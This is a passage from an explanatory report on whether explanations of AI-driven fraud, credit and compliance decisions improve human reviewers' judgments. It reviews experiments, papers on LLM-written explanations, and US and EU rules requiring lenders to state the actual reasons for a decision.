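where *D* is the value of the legitimate payments that analysts declined, *M* is the value of the frauds they missed, and *L* is the value of all the legitimate payments. Declining a good $100 order costs $80, because the customer may pay another way and will probably come back. Missing a $100 fraud costs $300. Legitimate orders count four times over because the researchers expected each customer to bring future business worth three times the current order. They treated an escalated payment as correctly decided but added ten minutes to its review time.

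| What the analysts saw | Regret | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Time per payment | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details only | 9.5 percent | 76.6 percent | 48.6 percent | 79.2 seconds | 5.9 percent |
| Details and score | 8.9 percent | 82.2 percent | 49.3 percent | 51.3 seconds | 2.2 percent |
| With SHAP | 9.7 percent | 81.9 percent | 38.4 percent | 67.3 seconds | 3.2 percent |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0 percent | 80.9 percent | 40.5 percent | 65.6 seconds | 2.8 percent |
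| With LIME | 11.6 percent | 83.2 percent | 38.7 percent | 57.7 seconds | 2.6 percent |
| With random data points | 9.0 percent | 82.7 percent | 38.7 percent | 56.3 seconds | 1.2 percent |
| With irrelevant data points | 9.7 percent | 81.2 percent | 29.9 percent | 62.2 seconds | 1.6 percent |

The score saved 28 seconds per payment. If the published times include the ten-minute penalty, as the paper implies, about 22 of those seconds came from fewer escalations. Accuracy also rose, but regret did not fall significantly. The score mainly helped analysts approve more legitimate payments, while missed frauds cost far more.

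None of the explanations significantly changed regret or accuracy compared with the score alone. Analysts took 16 seconds longer with SHAP and 14 seconds longer with TreeInterpreter. They took 6 seconds longer with LIME, but that difference could have been chance. Analysts also caught fewer frauds with explanations, but each condition contained only about 75 frauds, too few to show whether the explanations did real harm.

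The analysts nevertheless felt better informed. They were sure of their decision in 24 percent of cases with the score alone, 27 percent with SHAP, 33 percent with TreeInterpreter and 36 percent with LIME. But they did not escalate fewer payments, and LIME, which made them most confident, also had the highest regret. A vendor's survey showing that analysts are satisfied would therefore be weak evidence that explanations improve decisions.

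In interviews, one analyst said they abandoned explanations that made no sense, while another said they read and double-checked them. Some analysts may have checked the listed values more carefully than they would at work, which could account for part of the delay.

### Which design changes mattered

Amarasinghe and colleagues changed several things at once, so their experiment can't isolate the effect of each. Simple arithmetic shows that the share of fraud matters a great deal, however. Suppose the analysts in the 2021 study had caught and declined the same shares of payments, but only 15 percent of the payments had been fraudulent. For the details alone, accuracy would have been

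$$0.15\times0.359+0.85\times(1-0.157)\approx0.77$$

or 77 percent. The same calculation gives about 79 percent for SHAP and 80 percent for LIME. The explanations would then have beaten the details alone, although the analysts' behaviour had not changed. The score alone would still have come last, at 72 percent, so the share of fraud does not explain why the score lowered accuracy in one study and raised it in the other.

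Accuracy is also a poor measure when fraud is rare. In the 2022 study, someone who approved every payment would have been right 85 percent of the time, more often than the analysts in any condition. If fraudulent and legitimate payments had the same average value, approving everything would have led to a regret of about 13 percent, worse than the analysts' regret in any condition. The problem is more extreme in reviews of money-laundering alerts. At the community bank that GAO described, a reviewer who dismissed all 7,000 alerts would have agreed with the bank's final decision about 99.9 percent of the time.

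The two studies conflict less than Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest. They describe the gain from explanations in the earlier study as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues reported that it was not. So neither study gives good evidence that explanations improve decisions more than the score alone does.

### Explanations with no basis in the score

Two conditions in the 2022 study tested whether the content of an explanation mattered. In one, the software listed data points chosen at random from those available to the model. In the other, it listed trivia such as the house number or the seconds on the transaction's timestamp.

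The analysts noticed, and were less confident than with the real explanations. They also rated the quality of the information lower than when they had only the transaction details, even though those details were still on the screen. But regret was about the same as with the score alone or with real explanations.

This suggests that the real explanations added little to what the analysts could already see. It doesn't prove that a faithful explanation is no better than a random one, because all the analysts saw the explanations in the same order, with SHAP first and the random and irrelevant ones last. By then the analysts may have learned to ignore explanations, as Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect. Neither study measured how faithful the real explanations were.

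The setting may also have been unfavourable to explanations, because analysts saw only payments the model was uncertain about and received no feedback that might have taught them when an explanation was worth reading. But a bank's reviewers often work on doubtful cases too, so a vendor that sells explained alerts should be able to show that reviewers perform better with them than with the same alerts and only a score.

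### Faithful explanations of flawed credit decisions

Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, tested explanations of credit decisions for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator. The 8,860 participants were UK adults from an online panel, standing in for consumers rather than compliance staff. Each imagined having applied for a credit card, read the lender's message, and accepted or challenged the decision. They earned money for correct answers.

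Everyone judged the same five decisions, of which two were right and three were wrongful rejections. One rejection relied on a debt collection case that was not in the applicant's profile. Another turned down an applicant earning £180,000 because of a single debt collection case. The third did not take into account an income of £280,000.

The researchers randomly gave each participant one of four types of explanation. The first, a full list, showed six data points available to the algorithm, including any it had not used, beside the average for past applicants. The second showed only the factors the algorithm had considered, with their importance and whether they helped or hurt the application. The third added averages and sources to those factors, and the fourth also stated the rule the algorithm had applied.

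| Share of participants who judged correctly | Full list | Factors | Factors, averages and sources | The same, plus the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five decisions | 82 percent | 79 percent | 78 percent | 75 percent |
| Rejection based on a wrong input | 92 percent | 94 percent | 95 percent | 93 percent |
| Rejection based on one factor | 77 percent | 71 percent | 71 percent | 59 percent |
| Rejection that ignored a high income | 51 percent | 40 percent | 36 percent | 31 percent |

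The full list made the wrong input slightly harder to spot, with a difference of about 2 percentage points. Belton and colleagues suggest that this was because participants had more to read. According to the FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025), the full list had six rows in that case, while the list of factors had only the row with the mistake.

The full list had a larger advantage when the algorithm's logic was flawed. Belton and colleagues hypothesize that showing the £180,000 income next to an average of £43,166 gave participants an obvious reason to object. The other explanations left the income out, although participants could still find it in the applicant's profile. A second hypothesis is that information about the algorithm's logic led people to check whether the algorithm had followed it, and to stop asking whether it was sensible. One comparison supports this second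 hypothesis. Adding the rule, with everything else the same, lowered correct judgments by 12 points for the rejection based on one factor and by 5 points for the ignored income.

The explanations that did worst here were faithful: they listed what a simple algorithm had considered and, in one version, stated its rule. They gave people more information about how the algorithm had reached its decision, yet made them less likely to challenge a bad one. Even so, 76 to 78 percent of participants with these explanations were confident that they could challenge wrong decisions, compared with 72 percent of those who had the full list.

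The experiment had only one example of each error, so the results may partly reflect those particular applicants. The person with the £280,000 income was also using 80 percent of their credit limit and had a late payment, so there was some reason to accept that rejection. The experiment also had no group without an explanation.

These percentages don't apply to compliance staff, who have training and can consult other records, but they could fall into the same trap. An alert that lists nine cash deposits just under the reporting threshold prompts the reviewer to confirm that the deposits took place. If the alert also showed that the customer runs a busy shop, the reviewer would have a reason to question whether the deposits were suspicious.

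### Turning importance scores into prose

In *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk*, Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models preserve a ranking of factors. They trained two models to predict defaults on consumer loans and ranked the 24 factors behind each prediction, using SHAP for the more complex model. They then gave the rankings for 500 loans to GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

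The language models reproduced the ranking correctly in 2,999 of 3,000 outputs. In the exception, Claude changed "Past 2 Years" to "Past 2 Months" in a factor's name. This is reassuring, but the instructions told the models to copy the list in the same order and add no explanation, so the test doesn't show whether they can describe a ranking accurately in prose.

When the researchers withheld the ranking and asked for the four most important factors, the language models did much worse. Without examples, they named 6 to 23 percent of the right factors on average, depending on the models involved. Picking four of the 24 factors at random would get about 17 percent right. With two worked examples, the figure rose to between 18 and 52 percent. Geng and colleagues warn that a language model may choose plausible factors that do not reflect how the credit model made its prediction.

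*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence about explanations written in prose. It describes a system at OCBC, a bank in Singapore, that looks for money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move stolen money. A model scores each customer on 280 data points. SHAP identifies the ten that contributed most to the score, and a language model turns them into a list of red flags with reasons.

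Evaluators scored this text for 20 confirmed mules from 1 to 5. For factual accuracy, the open model GPT-OSS-120B scored 4.20, Qwen3-Next 3.65 and Gemma 3 2.55. The bank chose GPT-OSS-120B. The most common mistakes across all three were misreading the ratio of incoming to outgoing money and exaggerating SHAP values, occasionally by a factor of ten.

A tenfold error can greatly change how important a data point appears. In one of the paper's examples, a recent rise in incoming money has a SHAP value of +0.34. Because the bank's SHAP values are on a logarithmic scale, this multiplies the odds that the customer is a mule by $e^{0.34}$, or about 1.4. A value of 3.4 would multiply them by about 30. The paper's suggested wording, "a sudden spike in inflows", would fit either value, so a reader could not tell from it whether the rise was a minor or decisive factor.

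Written explanations can also hide a sensitive factor. The evaluators gave higher marks to text that matched recognised patterns of mule activity, such as money passing quickly through an account. But the most influential data point in OCBC's model, averaged over 400 customers, was the customer's age. If a bank chooses a language model partly for how well its text fits those patterns, it may end up with explanations that play down age and emphasise the movement of money. Alerts would then look more convincing, but the bank would be less likely to notice that its model flags older customers more often.

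### Evidence from money-laundering investigators

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare the decisions of money-laundering or fraud investigators with and without explanations. The available studies measure opinions, drafting time or the performance of a whole system.

In *Knowledge-Integrated Representation Learning for Crypto Anomaly Detection under Extreme Label Scarcity*, Na, Park and colleagues (2026) asked 24 professionals with experience in areas such as cryptocurrency transactions and compliance to review two suspicious cases. For each case, they saw a list of transaction features and a written explanation that linked the transaction to a known type of financial crime. They rated the written explanation higher than the list on trust, usefulness, clarity and other measures. The published test statistics for trust imply p-values of about 0.03, which is weaker evidence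 than the 0.001 given in the abstract.

Na and colleagues did not test whether the professionals made better decisions. The software chose each explanation by how closely it resembled the transaction and related news, and the researchers did not check whether the alert depended on that explanation. The higher ratings are therefore evidence that the explanations were plausible, not that they were faithful or useful.

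*Co-Investigator AI* (2025) concerns a later step, drafting suspicious activity reports. According to the paper, the tool's drafts were about 70 percent complete on average and saved investigators around 61 percent of their time. Neither figure measures whether the tool helps investigators decide which customers to report.

OCBC's system has had the most realistic trial, a month of live use by three full-time analysts. They confirmed 89 percent of its alerts as mules, compared with 61 percent under the bank's old rules, and monthly alerts rose from 211 to 302. The analysts reported that the explanatory text made alerts easier to assess. But the system introduced a new detection model as well as explanations, so the improvement may have come entirely from better detection.

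Persuasive text could also raise the success rate even if the system found no more mules, because an alert counts as a success when an analyst confirms it, and the analysts saw the system's text. The bank also uses confirmed cases to retrain the model, so a wrongly accepted alert could train it to flag similar customers. OCBC could measure the text's effect on analysts by hiding it on a random half of alerts and having investigators who had not read it recheck a sample of the decisions.

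## When is checkable evidence enough without a faithful explanation?

A lawyer who reads clause 12 beside Article 28(2) can confirm the breach without knowing why the system flagged the agreement. Payment reviewers rarely find a single fact that settles a case this way. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let a person verify the AI's answer. Fok and Weld consider faithfulness less important for a single, isolated decision.

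### The verification argument

Fok and Weld's main example is a maze. An AI answers that a path leads from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, a person must either trust the answer or solve the maze. If the AI also draws the path, the person can trace it in seconds, and it makes no difference how the AI found it. They compare this to NP-complete problems, which probably take very long to solve but whose solutions are quick to check.

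An AI can even be much worse than the person and still help. Fok and Weld imagine Avery, who sorts images into 1,000 categories and is right 80 percent of the time, working with an AI that is right 10 percent of the time. Avery can always tell whether the AI's answer is right, and works alone when it is wrong. Avery's accuracy is then

$$0.10+0.90\times0.80=0.82$$

or 82 percent. A lawyer searching a long agreement for the unlawful clause could benefit in the same way, provided that wrong suggestions are quick to dismiss.

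Fok and Weld also sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanation let people check the answer. In the five cases where it did, people and AI together beat both the people alone and the AI alone. In 21 of the other 24, the combination did not beat both, including in the first study of fraud analysts, by Jesus and colleagues. In the remaining three it did, but the AI's answers and confidence scores produced the same gain without an explanation. However, Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known, and the five successes came from tasks such as mazes and quiz questions.

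Highlighted text is sometimes enough to verify an AI's answer, but not always. If a trusted source states that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm, highlighting that sentence is enough to confirm his birthplace. But highlighted praise in a film review does not establish whether the whole review is favourable. In Fok and Weld's example, the AI highlights the praise and classes the review as positive, but the reviewer ends by calling the film terrible.

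The Default Assistant, a tool for checking debt-collection files, gives users quotations they can check instead of hints about the model's reasoning. Worledge and colleagues cite Fok and Weld's research as a reason for this design. Law students who used the tool worked faster and made fewer mistakes.

### Applying the argument to the flagged agreement

The argument holds for clause 12 on its own. If the clause lets the supplier appoint sub-processors without notice, the company needs to have it changed, whether the system relied on the clause or on the template's footer. If the system relied on the footer, its flag is what Fok and Weld call "right for the wrong reason". A faithful highlight would then mark the footer, which would be less useful to this reviewer. Even a reviewer who did not dismiss the flag would have to start the search from the beginning.

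The argument is weaker if clause 31 grants the missing right to object. Fok and Weld describe a harder maze with three exits, where the question is which exit is nearest. Drawing the path to one exit shows that the path exists, but not that the paths to the other two are longer. They expect people would need to see the shortest path to each exit. Judging a whole agreement is similar, because the reviewer needs to see every clause that affects sub-processors.

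Faithfulness alone would not solve this problem, because if the system relied only on clause 12, a faithful highlight would still leave out clause 31. The reviewer needs complete evidence. A company can measure completeness by having lawyers list the relevant clauses in a sample of agreements, then counting how many of them the tool displays.

Risk scores are even harder to check, because there may be no fact that shows whether the score is right. An investigator can confirm that a customer made nine cash deposits just under the reporting threshold, but the deposits do not prove that the customer was avoiding a report. Credit decisions concern whether a borrower will repay, which the application may not show. Fok and Weld imagine two identical loan applications that receive the same prediction, but one borrower repays and the other defaults.

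In such cases a reviewer has to rely partly on the system's record. Fok and Weld think it is reasonable to follow the AI when people can expect it to be more accurate than they are, even if it turns out to be wrong. For example, a reviewer who knows that a system rarely raises false alarms could accept its alarms and spend the time saved checking cases it has cleared. This requires reliable error rates for each type of case. A faithful explanation might give the reviewer a reason to doubt a score, such as its dependence on a postcode, but in the experiments with fraud analysts, listing the data points behind a score had no measurable benefit.

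A highlight also doesn't help a reviewer find breaches that the system missed. If the system flags nothing, the reviewer has no passage to check. Finding one lawful clause does not prove that the whole agreement is lawful, just as finding one invalid path through the maze does not prove that every path is invalid.

Serious defects can remain in approved files. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases in which the Los Angeles court had granted a default judgment. In 4 percent, a major defect should have prevented the judgment. Another 10 percent had inconsistencies that should have reduced the sum, and 32 percent had errors that called for an amendment. These figures describe the court's ordinary review, not an AI's mistakes, but a company could audit the agreements its system passes in the same way. If 4 percent of them had a major defect, a random sample of 74 would have about a 95 percent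 chance of including at least one:

$$1-0.96^{74}\approx0.95$$

### Purposes that need the actual basis

Fok and Weld limit their argument to decisions on individual cases. They accept that faithful explanations may be useful for audits, debugging, and predicting how a model will behave on new cases.

Checking individual flags can leave discrimination hidden. Suppose two groups of suppliers each submit 100 agreements, and 40 in each group contain an unlawful sub-processor clause. The system flags 36 of the 40 in one group and 12 of the 40 in the other, and highlights the right clause every time. Lawyers check all 48 flags and confirm them. Yet the system is three times as likely to catch an unlawful clause from the first group, perhaps because it reacts to foreign company names. The lawyers never see the 32 unlawful agreements it missed, so their checks don't reveal the disparity.

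Accurate data can hide a similar problem in lending. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records can serve as proxies for unfair lending practices. An applicant could confirm every entry in a rental record and still not learn that the model used the record as a proxy for ethnicity.

A tester can look for a hidden basis by changing a suspected characteristic and comparing the results between groups. Worledge and colleagues gave defendants names that people associate with different races and genders, and found no meaningful differences in the Default Assistant's accuracy. They used quotations to support individual decisions and this separate test to look for bias. A test with names would not detect every proxy, though, because a system could ignore names and still react to addresses.

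To predict the system's errors on later documents, a reviewer also needs to know what it relies on. If it flagged an agreement because it recognised the template, a highlight on clause 12 is enough to confirm the breach in that agreement but misleads the reviewer about what the system will flag in later ones.

A developer repairing the system has the same need. If the highlight misled them, they might add hundreds of sub-processor clauses to the training data but leave the footers in place, and the system could keep using its shortcut. To repair the system, the developer would remove the footers, retrain it, and confirm that changing a footer no longer changes the verdict.

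People affected by a decision need to know the actual reason for it so that they can challenge it or improve their chances. Suppose a lender tells an applicant that her income is too low, but the model rejected her because of her short time at her address. She may be able to confirm that her income is low, but if she finds a better-paid job and reapplies, the model may reject her again for the same undisclosed reason.

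### Reasons that US lenders must give

US law requires lenders to give actual reasons for denying credit. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act's ban on lending discrimination, requires them to give the applicant specific principal reasons or notice of the right to receive them. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* quotes the rule that citing the lender's internal standards or the applicant's failure to reach a qualifying score is not enough.

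The official commentary on this duty, from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), puts faithfulness ahead of plausibility. CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* requires that the reasons "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a scoring system must disclose every factor that was a principal reason, even if the applicant cannot see how that factor, such as the age of a car, relates to creditworthiness.

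The same principle applies to the sample forms in the regulation's Appendix C, which list common reasons as a checklist. If the actual reason is not on the list, the lender may not tick the closest one. For example, a lender that considers only bank references should write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references". This wording appears in a copy on CustomsMobile, which the site last checked for updates on August 24, 2026.

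The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so listing "length of residence" is enough. The commentary also advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. Regulation B therefore requires a short, faithful list of factors but not an account of how the model works.

Lenders may select the reasons in several ways. One accepted method compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average for applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark. Another uses the average for all applicants. The following invented example uses the first method, with a pass mark of 70 points.

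| Factor | Applicant's points | Average for people who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of residence | 10 | 25 | 15 |
| Bank references | 5 | 15 | 10 |
| Income | 30 | 35 | 5 |
| Total | 45 | 75 | 30 |

The lender would list length of residence and bank references. Because the score is a sum of points, the shortfalls also show what would change the decision. Raising both factors to the average would add 25 points and bring the applicant to exactly 70.

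This is harder when factors interact, as they do in many machine-learning models. A factor's SHAP value can then differ from the effect of removing it, so two lenders using the same model could give an applicant different principal reasons. The commentary accepts other methods if their results are "substantially similar" to those of the averaging methods, but a complex model may have no separate points to average.

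A reviewer's own reasons do not always replace the model's. If a score falls in a grey area and a person then assesses the application and denies it, the commentary requires reasons from both stages. A reviewer who finds a sound reason for refusal may therefore still have to report what lowered the score. If the lender obtained a credit score from elsewhere, disclosing the factors that lowered it does not satisfy the duty to explain why the lender denied the application.

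On May 12, 2025, the CFPB withdrew two circulars on how these duties apply to AI (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). Circular 2022-03 stated that a lender could not excuse non-compliance because its technology was "too complicated or opaque to understand" (quoted in ABA Banking Journal, 2022). Circular 2023-03 added that lenders using AI could not rely on checklist reasons that did not reflect the real ones. America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* quotes the agency as saying that the withdrawal is not necessarily final, but that it should not enforce or rely on the guidance.

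*CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026) reports that the CFPB issued Circular 2026-03 in May 2026, with much the same message about complex algorithms as Circular 2022-03. The numbers and content are so similar that this may be a mix-up. A lender's duty to give its actual reasons comes from the regulation, not from either circular.

The CFPB changed other parts of Regulation B in 2026. A rule effective from July 21 removed all references to disparate impact, the legal theory that a neutral-looking practice can be discriminatory because of its effects, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. The law firm adds that courts may not agree with the CFPB's interpretation. The official summary in the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* lists changes on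 disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants and special credit programmes, but none on stated reasons. A lender must therefore still disclose that it used rental history, even though the regulation no longer refers to the unequal effects this may have.

### What EU law requires

The EU Court of Justice ruled on a similar question in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The GDPR entitles people subject to such decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The court held that this means an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data to reach the result, and that providing a complex formula is not enough. It suggested that telling the person how far different personal data would have changed the result might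 be enough. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests.

The court's suggestion is close to a counterfactual edit. A lender can change the applicant's recorded income, run the model again, and report whether the decision changes. That report can be faithful even if nobody can describe everything the model does.

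Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation has to cover the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. This is less specific than Regulation B, which requires the factors actually scored. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing individuals' creditworthiness, except to detect financial fraud, but not ordinary contract review. A supplier would therefore generally have no claim under Article 86 when a company's system flags its agreement.

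Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 and the main requirements for these high-risk systems would apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing those requirements, which include Articles 13 and 14, to as late as December 2027. Lenders therefore need to check which date is in force.

### Duties about internal review

Articles 13 and 14 concern the organisations and staff that use a high-risk system, not the people it affects. Article 13 requires the system to be designed so that the organisation using it can interpret its output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires human oversight by people who can interpret the output, override it, and stay alert to the tendency to rely on it too much. Neither article requires a faithful explanation of each output. A bank might meet much of what they require with clear instructions, published error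 rates and evidence that reviewers can check. But if staff mistook a highlight for the system's reasoning, it would be harder for them to interpret the output.

Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) reports that US bank regulators' guidance on managing model risk no longer applies to generative AI or AI agents, which now come under broader rules on risk management and governance. Canada appears to expect more. Friesen (2026) reports in *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how* that banks and insurers there had less than a year from July 2026 to show regulators how their AI makes decisions.

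A bank can have one of these duties without the other. If a US bank uses a language model to help decide on loans, the model-risk guidance no longer covers it, but Regulation B still entitles rejected applicants to the actual reasons. If the bank uses the model to sort money-laundering alerts, there may be no applicant to inform, and the main questions are whether the alerts are accurate and whether investigators can check them.

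### Is faithfulness too much to ask?

*Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) points out that a modern model can contain millions of interdependent values, so people may be unable to understand a full explanation of its criteria. *Explainable AI works but only when we don't need it* (2023) argues that the proven guarantees for explanation methods hold mainly in simple cases. It compares them to guarantees for software that sorts data into groups, which required such strong assumptions that anyone could have seen the groups by looking at the data.

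Insisting on a model that people can understand may also mean choosing a less accurate one in some settings, including parts of medicine, as Babic and Cohen (2023) warn in *Algorithmic Explainability*. In an invented contract example, a simple checker finds 85 of 100 unlawful agreements and a complex one finds 95, so a company that chooses the simple checker signs ten more of them. Rudin disputes that such a gap is usual for data in tables, but contracts are text. Babic and Cohen still do not recommend explaining the complex model afterwards, which they call "fool's gold". They would rather face the trade-off openly.

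A limited claim, such as the result of editing clause 12, is much easier to check because a company can test it even if nobody fully understands the model. Regulation B's principal reasons and the EU court's suggestion about changed data are similarly limited. A limited claim can still miss an influence that nobody thought to test, so a discrimination audit needs a wider range of edits than a letter to one applicant does.

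Companies can also keep the complex model and base the decision on evidence. The model can search a contract for suspicious clauses while a lawyer decides from the text whether each one is lawful. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind divided fact-checking in a similar way. The AI decided the cases where it was confident, and people who saw search results and quotations decided the rest. Together they were right 91.3 percent of the time, compared with 87.7 percent for the AI alone and 89.3 percent when people decided the remaining cases without help. This gain did not require a simpler model or a faithful explanation, but nobody reviewed the cases where the AI was confident.

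A lender has no such alternative when a complex score leads directly to a refusal. If it cannot establish the principal reasons for the refusal, it cannot give the notice that Regulation B requires, however accurate the score is. It would then have to use a model whose reasons it can identify, or have people decide without the score.

### Matching explanations to purposes

Hullman, Guo and Ustun (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, argue that people should design and evaluate an explanation for a specific use, and propose using decision theory to define that use. Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI* finds that engineers, the organisations that deploy AI and those that govern it want explanations for different purposes, from improving performance to protecting against bias. For compliance flags, the main purposes call for the following explanations and tests.

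| Purpose | What the person needs | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm a breach that is visible in the text | The clause beside the rule; it need not be faithful | Compare reviewers' accuracy on sound and unfounded flags, with and without the highlight |
| Judge whether the whole agreement complies | All relevant clauses, including exceptions | Have lawyers list the relevant clauses in a sample, and count how many the tool displays |
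| Act on a risk score | The system's record on similar cases, with facts for and against | Compare past scores with outcomes that the scores did not influence |
| Find breaches the system missed | A review of documents without flags; no highlight can replace it | Have lawyers read a random sample of them |
| Find a hidden or discriminatory basis | A faithful account, including influences that nobody suspected | Change names, templates and likely proxies, and compare missed breaches between groups |
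| Predict errors on the next documents | A faithful account of what changes the verdict | Ask people to predict verdicts on edited documents, then run the system |
| Repair the system | A faithful account that identifies the cause | Remove the suspected cause, retrain the system and repeat the edits |
| Tell an applicant why a lender refused credit | The principal factors the lender actually used | Change each stated factor and score the application again, then do the same for factors the notice left out |
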